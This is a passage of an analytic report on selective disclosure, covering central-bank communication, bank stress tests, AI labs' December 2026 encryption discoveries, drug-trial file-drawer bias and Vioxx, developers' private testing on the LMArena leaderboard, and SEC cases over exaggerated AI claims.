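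Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin raised a different worry in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). In their model, people want to be right but also want to match everyone else, like investors who will have to sell to other investors. Each person has some private evidence and hears the same official statement. If the two are equally precise, someone who only wanted to be right would weight them equally. But the official statement also helps people predict what others will do, so those who care equally about matching and being right give it two-thirds of the weight. An official error then pushes everyone in the same direction, and the private evidence that might have corrected it has less influence.

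Morris and Shin showed that a more precise official statement can therefore leave people further from the truth. Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that this happens only in unusual conditions. Let P be the precision of the official statement, Q the precision of each person's private evidence, and r the weight people put on matching others, from 0 to 1. Making the statement slightly more precise does harm only if

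P/Q < (1 − r)(2r − 1)

The right-hand side peaks at 1/8, when r is 0.75. The condition can therefore hold only if the official's information is less than an eighth as precise as an ordinary listener's, which is unlikely for a central bank with a large research staff. Svensson concluded that, with realistic numbers, the model supports openness.

### What the Federal Reserve believed in March 2007

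On March 28, 2007, Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke told Congress that the impact of trouble in subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit records, "seems likely to be contained". In May he said he did not expect significant spillovers to the economy or the financial system. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed 16 months later, in the worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

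The Fed's records suggest that Bernanke was not hiding something. A week before he testified, the committee that sets interest rates kept its main rate at 5.25% and named inflation as its predominant concern. Its members had become less certain about the outlook, and they dropped a sentence from their public statement that had mentioned only further rate rises. But if they had privately expected the mortgage losses to spread, they would have had a strong reason to cut rates, and they did not cut them until September.

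Some of Bernanke's colleagues were more worried than his words suggested. In June Janet Yellen, then president of the San Francisco Fed, told the committee that housing was still a "600-pound gorilla in the room". The sociologists Neil Fligstein, Jonah Brundage and Michael Schultz later studied the transcripts and found that the committee had failed to connect housing with the financial system, largely because its economic models treated the two separately.

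The record therefore points mainly to honest error. The Fed had a motive to calm investors, but in this case its officials seem to have been nearly as calm as they sounded. Bernanke had also hedged his sentence with "at this juncture" and "seems likely", which most people who quote it leave out.

### How publishing transcripts changed the discussion

The Fed releases full transcripts of its interest-rate committee's meetings about five years after each meeting. Until 1993, most committee members did not know the transcripts existed. They thought staff recorded the meetings to help write the minutes and then erased the tapes. After pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to publish old transcripts and keep making new ones.

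Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used this change as a natural experiment in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018). They sorted members' statements from 1987 to 2006 by topic with software, then compared new members with experienced ones before and after the change. New members had more to gain from impressing future readers, so publication should have affected them most.

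It made new members better prepared. When they discussed the economy, they covered more topics and used more figures. But in the debate on interest rates that followed, they asked fewer questions and stayed closer to others' views. Hansen and colleagues also measured whose topics other members later took up, and found that new members became more influential. They concluded that the gain from better preparation probably outweighed the loss from greater conformity.

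The finding slightly weakens the 2007 transcripts as evidence of what officials privately believed, since everyone in the room knew the public would one day read them. A member who thought the system was about to fail might have hesitated to say so on the record. The decision on interest rates is better evidence because it had immediate consequences.

### Two stress tests

By early 2009, few investors believed official assurances about US banks. The Fed and other regulators responded with a stress test, which estimated how much each bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would still have enough capital. European regulators published a larger test the following year.

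| | United States, May 2009 | European Union, July 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 19 | 91 |
| Banks that fell short | 10 | 7 |
| Total shortfall | $74.6 billion | €3.5 billion |
| Detail published | Estimated losses at each bank, by type of loan | Capital at each bank, and most banks' holdings of government bonds |
| Money to fill the gaps | The US Treasury would invest in any bank that could not raise enough privately | Each national government had to find its own |

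The US test helped to restore confidence. Nine of the ten banks covered their shortfalls without new government money, all except the car lender GMAC. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that regulators reduced several shortfalls after the banks objected, including Citigroup's from about $35 billion to $5.5 billion. But investors could compare the regulators' loss estimates with their own, and they knew that the Treasury would rescue a bank that failed the test.

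In Europe, investors were most afraid that a government might default. The 2010 test reduced the value of government bonds only if a bank held them for trading, and banks held most of theirs for the long term. Both Irish banks in the test, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, passed. Four months later Ireland needed an €85 billion rescue, including up to €35 billion for its banks. In March 2011 a tougher Irish test found that those two banks needed €18.5 billion, more than five times the shortfall the 2010 test found in the whole European Union.

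Part of that increase came from a worsening Irish economy and a higher capital requirement, so the comparison does not measure how far the 2010 test understated the problem. Miguel Faria-e-Castro, Joseba Martinez and Thomas Philippon offered an explanation for the difference between the two tests in *Runs versus Lemons* (2017). In their model, a government with plenty of money can reveal which banks are weak because it can stop the runs that follow, while a poorer government discloses less. European governments may have chosen a lenient test partly because they lacked the money to stop the runs a harsh one could have caused.

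### The encryption warnings of December 2 to 6

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in any practical amount of time. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so engineers have begun switching to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems.

The public was already nervous by the start of December 2026. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes rumours that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a 55-year-old problem with large implications for encryption. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the new encryption standards. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical.

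On Wednesday, December 2, US agencies issued two statements about a separate discovery. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US ones, told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, and that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

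The NSA also signed a milder statement with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The three wrote that the advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". They also praised American leadership at length and called the country's leading companies "a source of tremendous national pride and strength", which suggests that prestige influenced the wording too.

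The two statements are compatible, although The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile them. Spies can store an encrypted message today and read it once they can break the encryption, and a military secret may still matter in 20 years. The military therefore has good reason to hurry over a weakness that nobody can exploit yet, even if it poses no immediate danger to someone using a banking app. But the agencies did not explain this clearly, and many readers saw the same agency warn of a danger and play it down on the same day.

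Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, endorsed the faster switch. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) quotes the cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that other experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

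### The fall in bitcoin

Bitcoin owners authorise payments with digital signatures based on elliptic curves, one of the methods that a quantum computer could break. Nobody had said publicly whether the new discovery affected these signatures. *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that bitcoin fell by almost 14% on Thursday before recovering some of the loss, and that investors were also watching interest rates and other risks.

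James Butterfill of the investment firm CoinShares thought that fears about the NSA's call explained a significant part of the selling. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) adds that liquidations of cryptocurrency positions topped $2.2 billion in 24 hours. An exchange liquidates a position when a trader who has borrowed to bet on a price can no longer cover the losses. When the price is falling, these forced sales push it down further and can trigger more liquidations. Fear about encryption may therefore have started a fall that liquidations then deepened.

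Bitcoin fell 29%, from a peak of $61,243 on December 1 to a low of $43,303 on December 5, according to *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (Berkowitz, 2026). Shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply that week.

### Guesses in place of facts

The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that people who knew the details had promised to keep them secret, so the public had to rely on hints. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that the two main types of encryption on the web were affected. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was "broken".

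Cryptographers call a system "broken" when an attack is much faster than its designers thought possible, even if the attack is still too slow to use. The best publicly known attack on P-256 with ordinary computers takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be more than 200 million times as fast, and cryptographers would call the curve broken, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to complete it. Nobody has published the real figure, so Schneier's report, if correct, could describe anything from an attack of only theoretical interest to a serious danger.

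Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cleared up some of the confusion on Thursday. He told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, affected algorithms in current use, and was separate from Anthropic's published research. He saw "no immediate threat" and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The prime minister's office took the same view, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

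Britain's confirmation is useful but not fully independent. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the British agency learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. When asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, Whitehouse referred the questions to the NSA. British experts may well have checked the mathematics themselves, but the public cannot tell whether they did.

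### The companies' statement and the months before it

On Saturday, December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. Each had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the weaknesses did not affect the US post-quantum standards and "aren't an immediate threat to the public", and that they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". A US official told Axios that "the world is not ending", and the White House promoted the companies' statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

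Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the companies' statement and gave up the gain by mid-afternoon. At its peak, the rally recovered about 8% of the week's loss. Investors may have discounted the reassurance because they expected the companies to offer it whether or not it was true, or because the companies still had not said whether bitcoin's signatures were safe.

The two companies' actions are more informative than their assurances. They had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but brought that forward to the first half of 2027. They would be unlikely to rush such expensive work if they thought the weaknesses were harmless. But the new deadline is still months away, which fits their claim that the danger is not immediate. Britain kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for its most important systems, though Whitehouse stressed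 that it was not optional.

The next day, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the government and the companies had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them paused.

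If this account is right, the companies left out something important on Saturday. A plausible chance that they could crack encryption with enough computing power is much more alarming than weaknesses that "aren't an immediate threat", although both descriptions can be true. They also defended their research by arguing that slowing it would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, but didn't mention that the government had asked for a pause, so readers could not tell that they might be taking a side in a dispute. But VandeHei names no sources for these claims, and the public record does not show what the companies privately believed about the danger.

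### What they withheld and why

The agencies and companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish the methods of attack. Keeping the methods secret is easy to justify, as it was for the unrepaired Mythos flaws, though the case for withholding the algorithms' names is weaker. A name would tell attackers where to look, but *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA had already told operators to remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used to secure websites. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a popular encryption library, inferred from that guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. Skilled attackers could make the same inference, while ordinary users and bitcoin holders had to guess.

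Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries. The dates might reveal how fast their models are improving, but they would help an attacker far less than the methods would. They would also let outsiders check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly" and see how long officials waited before warning the public. VandeHei reports that the NSA published its warning sooner than the companies expected, which counts against the suspicion that it delayed.

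Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept quiet so that it could read other people's messages. The agency's two jobs give it a motive, but Soghoian offers no evidence that it did this and accepts that only people with access to classified information can know.

### Where the comparison with a bank run breaks down

Bitcoin resembles the bank in Diamond and Dybvig's model. Its price depends on what other people will pay, so holders have a reason to sell if they expect others to, whatever they think of the mathematics. Soghoian warns that a rushed switch to new encryption could take important systems down and would cost far more than a planned one. In both cases officials had a legitimate reason to keep people calm.

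Depositors' confidence can help a bank survive, but confidence doesn't make an encryption method harder to break. A central banker facing a run wants depositors to do nothing, whereas security officials needed thousands of organisations to start expensive work quickly. If officials had reassured everyone completely, many organisations would have put the work off.

No one could offer an equivalent of deposit insurance either. The closest thing was the replacement encryption standards, which already existed. Whitehouse could point out that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic and that many devices would receive it through automatic updates. This gave people some reason to trust his advice not to worry about their bank accounts. Bitcoin holders had no such protection, because changing Bitcoin's signatures requires broad agreement among the people who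 run the network.

The regulators who ran the 2009 stress test could prove their frankness by publishing each bank's losses, but security officials could not publish the attack without arming criminals. They could borrow the Fed's practice of releasing its records after a delay. Anthropic and OpenAI could commit now to publishing the dates and methods once most organisations have switched, when doing so will be much less dangerous. In the meantime, they could publish cryptographic hashes of the documents, as Anthropic did for the Mythos flaws, so that others could detect any changes to the documents.

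## Choosing which test results to publish: drug trials and AI benchmarks

Anthropic and OpenAI kept their attacks on encryption secret because the details could have helped criminals. A company that withholds a disappointing test score rarely has that excuse, and it can badly mislead people even if every score it publishes is true. The best measurements of the effect of selective publication come from medicine, because US drug companies must show a regulator results that they can leave out of medical journals.

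*Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) traces the "file drawer problem" to the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who named it in 1979. If researchers test 100 useless treatments at the usual 5% significance level, about five will appear to work by chance. In Rosenthal's worst case, journals publish only those five results and the other 95 stay in file drawers, so readers conclude that every published treatment works.

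### What happened to 74 antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance about each trial it plans to rely on, including how it will measure success. It must later submit the results on those measures, along with the raw data. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's reviews to list 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and then searched the journals for each trial.

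| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Journals published 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) seemed to show that the drug worked. The FDA had judged only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) to be positive.

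All 11 recast trials had failed on their primary outcome, the measure the company had named in advance as the main test. Each article highlighted a different, favourable result as if it had been the main one. Nine articles left out the failed result, and the other two gave it less prominence.

Turner and colleagues also calculated effect sizes, which express the gap between patients on the drug and those on a placebo in standard deviations. The average was 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. An effect of 0.31 means that the average patient on the drug does better than about 62% of those on the placebo. At 0.41, the figure is about 66%. The drugs still worked, but less well than doctors would have concluded from the journals.

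If the journals had reported the published trials exactly as the FDA saw them, the average would have been 0.37. Leaving out trials therefore accounts for about 0.06 of the inflation, and the way the articles presented the published ones accounts for about 0.04.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Either would have misled doctors, but only a failure to submit would show that companies were selectively reporting their results. The recast trials are stronger evidence against the authors, who wrote the articles knowing which outcome they had promised to measure.

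In a follow-up under the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials. Of the 15 unsuccessful trials, seven were reported accurately and six were never published. One article pooled the other two and used a different statistical method to produce a positive result. Accurate reporting of unsuccessful trials had risen from 11% to 47%. The inflation of the effect size had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

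The sample is only four drugs, and five of the six missing trials tested one of them, vilazodone. The pattern is still encouraging, particularly because the researchers found no reporting bias for the two newest drugs.

### How Merck presented the heart risk of Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. It was meant to relieve arthritis without the stomach bleeding that older painkillers can cause, and it earned Merck more than $2.5 billion a year, according to Berman (2021). Merck tested this in a trial called VIGOR, in which more than 8,000 patients took either Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen. *The New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000, and they showed that Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems than naproxen.

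Patients on Vioxx also had more heart attacks than those on naproxen, 17 compared with four in the data the article used. The authors gave only percentages and described the difference as a reduction in risk from naproxen. No patients took a placebo, so the trial alone could not show which drug was responsible. But to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks, while aspirin, which doctors prescribe to prevent them, prevents roughly a third.

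The true gap was wider because the article had left out three heart attacks, all among patients on Vioxx. Including them raised the relative risk from 4.25 to 5, as the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), disclosed five years later in *Expression of Concern*. A memo that lawyers had subpoenaed showed that at least two of the authors knew about the three cases four and a half months before publication, in time to add them. The editors also found from a computer disk that someone had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before the authors submitted it.

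Merck replied that the three heart attacks had happened after the trial's planned cut-off date. The editors answered in 2006 that the trial had stopped counting heart attacks a month before it stopped counting stomach problems, so it counted the drug's benefits for longer than its harms. If Merck had published its plan before the trial began, outsiders could have objected to the two dates before anyone knew the results.

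The FDA had the fuller data and made them public in 2001. It added a warning about heart risk to the drug's label in April 2002, as *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* recounts. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, after another trial compared the drug with a placebo and ruled out the naproxen explanation. That trial found 16 additional heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients.

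More than 80 million people had taken Vioxx by then. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* multiplies that number by the added risk found in the trial to suggest a possible 1.3 million additional heart attacks and strokes. This estimate is probably far too high, because it assumes that every user faced the same risk as the trial's patients, many of whom took the drug for years.

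### What Vioxx cost Merck and what anyone proved

Merck's shares fell 27% on the day of the withdrawal, which cut the company's market value by about $27 billion. Several settlements followed:

- In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to people who said Vioxx had injured them, without admitting fault (Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Vioxx Lawsuits for $4.85 Billion Without Admitting Fault* (2007)).
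- In 2010 it settled suits that shareholders had brought in the company's name. The terms included registering its clinical trials with the government, which a spokesman said was already done or under way, according to Claims Journal's *Drugmaker Merck Settles Shareholder Lawsuits Related to Vioxx* (2010).
- In 2011 it agreed to pay $950 million to end criminal and civil cases brought by the US government.
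- In 2016 it agreed to pay $830 million, plus legal fees, to investors who said it had misled them.

Merck's three cash settlements with victims, investors and the government total about $6.6 billion. Merck sold $2.5 billion of Vioxx a year, or nearly $10 billion between the VIGOR article and the withdrawal. Not all of that was profit, and Merck would have made some of those sales even with a clear warning, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the delay was profitable. But a manager who expected the settlements might still have been tempted to delay.

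According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme Sentenced*, Merck pleaded guilty to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, and paid a fine of $321.6 million. This was the company's only criminal conviction. The government also claimed that Merck's representatives had misled people about the drug's heart safety, but that claim was part of the civil settlement, so no court ruled on it. Fox Business' *Merck to Pay $950 Million to Settle Vioxx Probe* quotes Merck's general counsel as saying the company had acted "responsibly and in good faith", and reports that the government accepted there was no basis for finding that senior managers took part in the marketing offence.

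The memo and the disk therefore prove that the two authors knew about data the paper omitted, but not why it was omitted. They may have sincerely thought that the cut-off date justified the omission. That defence is much weaker for the data that someone deleted before the first submission.

### Registration, and a law that the FDA barely enforced

Registering a trial before it starts makes the trial harder to hide, because anyone can look up the entry and ask what happened. It also makes switching outcomes harder, because the entry records what the researchers planned to measure.

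The United States opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but many researchers ignored it. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. Registrations rose 73% within five months in 2005. A 2007 law required companies and universities to register most drug and device trials and to post the results, usually within a year of completion, whether or not a journal published them. The FDA can fine violators up to about $10,000 a day.

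Compliance has been poor. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in a 2020 *Lancet* paper that, of 4,209 trials whose results were due, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Companies did better than universities. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general checked 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health and found that only about half had reported on time.

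The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. By then the possible fines had exceeded $5 billion, and Turner and colleagues note that the government had collected none of it. They blame a lack of political will.

Reporting nevertheless improved, so fines cannot be the main reason. Journals could penalize unregistered trials more easily, by rejecting the papers, though some still publish them. Lawsuits and bad publicity probably helped too. In the 2022 study's list, all 22 of the newer trials with a registry number were published in some form, while none of the six unpublished trials had a registry number. This fits the idea that registration works, but the unregistered trials may mostly date from a time when companies hid failures more freely.

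The FDA's power over sales did more to make companies disclose their trials than its power to fine. Turner and colleagues had a full list of trials to compare with the journals only because companies had to submit them to get an antidepressant approved, and no agency holds such a list for AI models.

### Meta's 27 private entries

The closest AI equivalent to a file drawer is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by the company Arena, formerly LMArena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The company turns millions of votes into a score for each model. A lead of 400 points means voters should prefer the higher-scoring model ten times as often as the lower-scoring one.

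In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers entered many versions of a model on LMArena's leaderboard under false names and published only the score of the one they released. They counted 27 such entries from Meta in March 2025, just before it launched Llama 4, and ten from Google over three months. Meta had 43 when entries on a separate leaderboard for images were included. The researchers identified the entries by asking the models who had made them. TechCrunch points out that this method is not foolproof, but LMArena did not dispute the count in its reply.

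To see what a developer could gain, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which sells competing models and had complained to LMArena about its treatment on the leaderboard. That is a reason to check their work, and LMArena did so immediately.

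LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argued that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was ordinary statistical noise. The gap was noise, but this supports the criticism, because a developer that can choose the higher of two scores benefits from noise. LMArena also estimated the benefit of private testing at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it disappears as new visitors vote. It added that any developer could test privately, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models.

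### How much luck adds to the best of 27 scores

Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score. Each score is the true level plus random noise that averages zero. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the highest score will be, on average, about two standard deviations above the true level.

The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points either way, or a standard deviation of about 11. Four times as many votes would halve both.

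| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | Points gained by luck | Points gained with four times the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 11 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 12 |

LMArena's estimate of 11 points is therefore reasonable for scores based on thousands of votes. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation that suggested larger gains, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena correctly objects that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions differ. If the versions do differ, part of the gain comes from finding a better model, which is a legitimate purpose of testing.

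A gain of 22 points means little in practice, because a gap that size implies that voters would prefer the luckier of two equal models only about 53% of the time. On a crowded leaderboard, though, it could move a model up several places, and the developer can put the new rank in a headline.

Meta gained more by entering a different version of Llama 4 from the one it released to the public. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the entry, which reached second place, gave longer and livelier answers than the public version. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta had labelled its entry "experimental", but LMArena wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the company should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

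LeCun's remark that Meta had "fudged" the Llama 4 results supports this account. He was probably not a direct witness, since The Decoder reports that he had almost no involvement in the company's language models after the first Llama. He also said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was so upset that he sidelined the whole group responsible. If so, the group at least embarrassed Zuckerberg, and may have misled him as well as the public.

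The leaderboard has since changed its rules. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Scores from private testing are preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. New votes reduce the effect of luck because they were not used to choose the winner. If Arena added 2,000 new votes to 1,000 old ones, the 22-point advantage would shrink to about seven.

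Arena still lets developers test as many private versions as it has room for, and still gives them the results privately. Fresh votes cannot correct for a developer that chooses a version whose style pleases Arena's visitors over a more accurate one. Private testing also gives developers real users' questions to train on. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that the result is weak evidence about human voters because the test uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge.

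### What developers disclose about ability and danger

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of information they could disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by five. Part of the fall in the average is due to changes in the index itself, because the researchers made the test harder by rewriting many of the questions and also added new companies.

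Companies usually published evaluations of capabilities and risks, but were much worse at explaining their methods. Few outsiders could repeat the tests, and only some companies let them examine a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much of its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

The index measures whether a company published evaluations, so it can't show whether the company left out the ones with the worst results. By that standard, the antidepressant makers would have looked fairly open, with 51 published articles.

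Risk disclosures are often too vague to be proved wrong. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the 500 most downloaded open models on the website Hugging Face. Almost all had a model card (a page describing the model), and 75% of the cards included some safety information. In many, this was only a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no description of any test. Popular models were no better documented than others, which suggests that the people downloading them don't reward developers for candour.

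### Registering AI evaluations in advance

An AI developer could register its tests as drug companies do. The entry would name the test, the exact version of the model, the tools it may use, the number of attempts at each question and the score that counts. Otherwise, the developer could choose any of these after seeing the results. Drug researchers have exploited such choices. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes an article that reported fewer ulcers after six months on the painkiller celecoxib, although its authors already had 12-month results that showed no advantage.

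Even publishing only the number of versions tested would help, and developers would not have to reveal anything else about the versions they abandoned. A reader who knew that Meta had entered 27 versions could subtract about two standard deviations from the winner's score or wait for new votes.

But registration would be easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A drug company can't secretly rehearse a trial with 400 patients, because doctors and ethics committees have to take part. A developer can run most benchmarks overnight on its own computers, register only the ones that went well, and then run them again officially. Registration would prevent this only if the questions were new to the developer or if someone could inspect its records of earlier runs.

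Announcing an AI test in advance can also spoil it, because the developer can prepare for the questions in a way that a patient's body can't prepare for a drug trial. The developer could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, as Anthropic did for the Mythos flaws. But a developer could publish hashes of 20 plans and later reveal only the most flattering one, so a registry would have to record how many plans each developer had filed and require the developer to reveal them all.

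Another problem is that a developer may change its model every week, whereas an approved drug stays the same for decades, so a result for last month's version may not apply to the current one. Registering every update would produce a mass of entries that nobody would read. It would be more practical to register one fixed list of tests and promise to run all of them on each released version. With 20 tests and a release every two weeks, that would produce about 520 results a year, most of them generated automatically, and any missing result would be obvious.

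A fixed list of tests suits capability benchmarks better than safety testing, because people looking for dangerous behaviour need to follow up on surprises. Drug trials can also reveal unexpected side effects, which researchers report separately from the planned outcomes. AI developers could do the same with unplanned tests, as long as nobody treats one that found nothing as proof of safety.

The FDA's experience suggests that a registry backed only by fines would achieve little unless the regulator was willing to impose them. Refusing to recognise unregistered results could work faster. Arena already does something similar for public models. Once a test has begun, the developer cannot stop it, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. Singh and colleagues want the same rule for private versions, with a limit of perhaps three at a time. Developers might respond by testing more in house,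 where nobody counts the attempts. A government choosing an AI supplier could discourage that by considering only scores from tests that bidders had registered in advance and that used questions they had never seen.

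## Legal penalties for false statements and protection for whistleblowers

A government can refuse to consider test scores it doesn't trust, but most investors and customers have to rely on what a developer tells them. The law protects them by punishing false statements. That only works if someone finds out that a statement was false, and the people most likely to know are the developer's own employees.

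### What shareholders have to prove

Shareholders who think a company has lied to them usually sue under Rule 10b-5. Suppose a listed developer announces that its model completes 90% of accounting tasks without help, although its own tests show 60%. Its shares rise from $100 to $120, then fall back when a newspaper publishes the real figure. Someone who bought at $120 would have to prove five things:

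- The statement was false or misleading. The internal tests would show this.
- The falsehood was material, or important to a reasonable investor.
- The company knew that the statement was false or was reckless about it.
- The buyer relied on the statement. For widely traded shares, courts presume this because the price reflects public information, so even a buyer who never read the announcement can sue.
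- The falsehood caused the loss. If the shares fell because the whole market did, the buyer recovers nothing.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) explains that courts decide whether an event that may never happen is material by considering both its probability and its size. A 1% chance of losing $10 billion has an expected cost of $100 million, which would matter a great deal to investors in a $1 billion company but hardly at all to investors in a $1 trillion one. The largest developers may therefore be free to leave out risks that a small company would have to report.

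Vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, escapes liability because courts assume that reasonable investors ignore it. According to Pao and colleagues, courts often treat general statements about safety or responsible governance as puffery. A developer can call itself "responsible" with little legal risk, but if it says that outsiders test every model before release, releasing one model without outside testing would make the statement false.

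Intent is often the hardest thing to prove. Under a 1995 law, investors must describe specific facts that point strongly to intent before they can demand the company's documents, so they often rely on former employees for inside evidence.

### The SEC's cases over AI washing

The SEC has less to prove than shareholders who sue. It doesn't have to show that anyone relied on a statement or lost money, and under some provisions it only has to prove negligence.

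In March 2024, the SEC (2024) settled its first AI-washing cases, against two investment advisers. Delphia had claimed that it fed clients' data into an AI system that could predict which companies were "about to make it big". The SEC found that Delphia had no such system and that the other adviser, Global Predictions, had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

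The case against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants, was more serious. SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes three misleading claims:

- Until September 2022, Presto called the system "our technology", although every unit in use ran on another company's software.
- After Presto introduced its own version, it told investors that the product eliminated human order taking. In fact, workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order. A later version still needed a person about 70% of the time.
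- Presto reported that at least 95% of orders went through without intervention, but it was counting only interventions by restaurant staff.

Several executives objected internally. One complained in January 2023 that Presto was giving investors its accuracy figure without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". The company corrected its claims only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. By then, investors had put in about $65 million through two private share sales.

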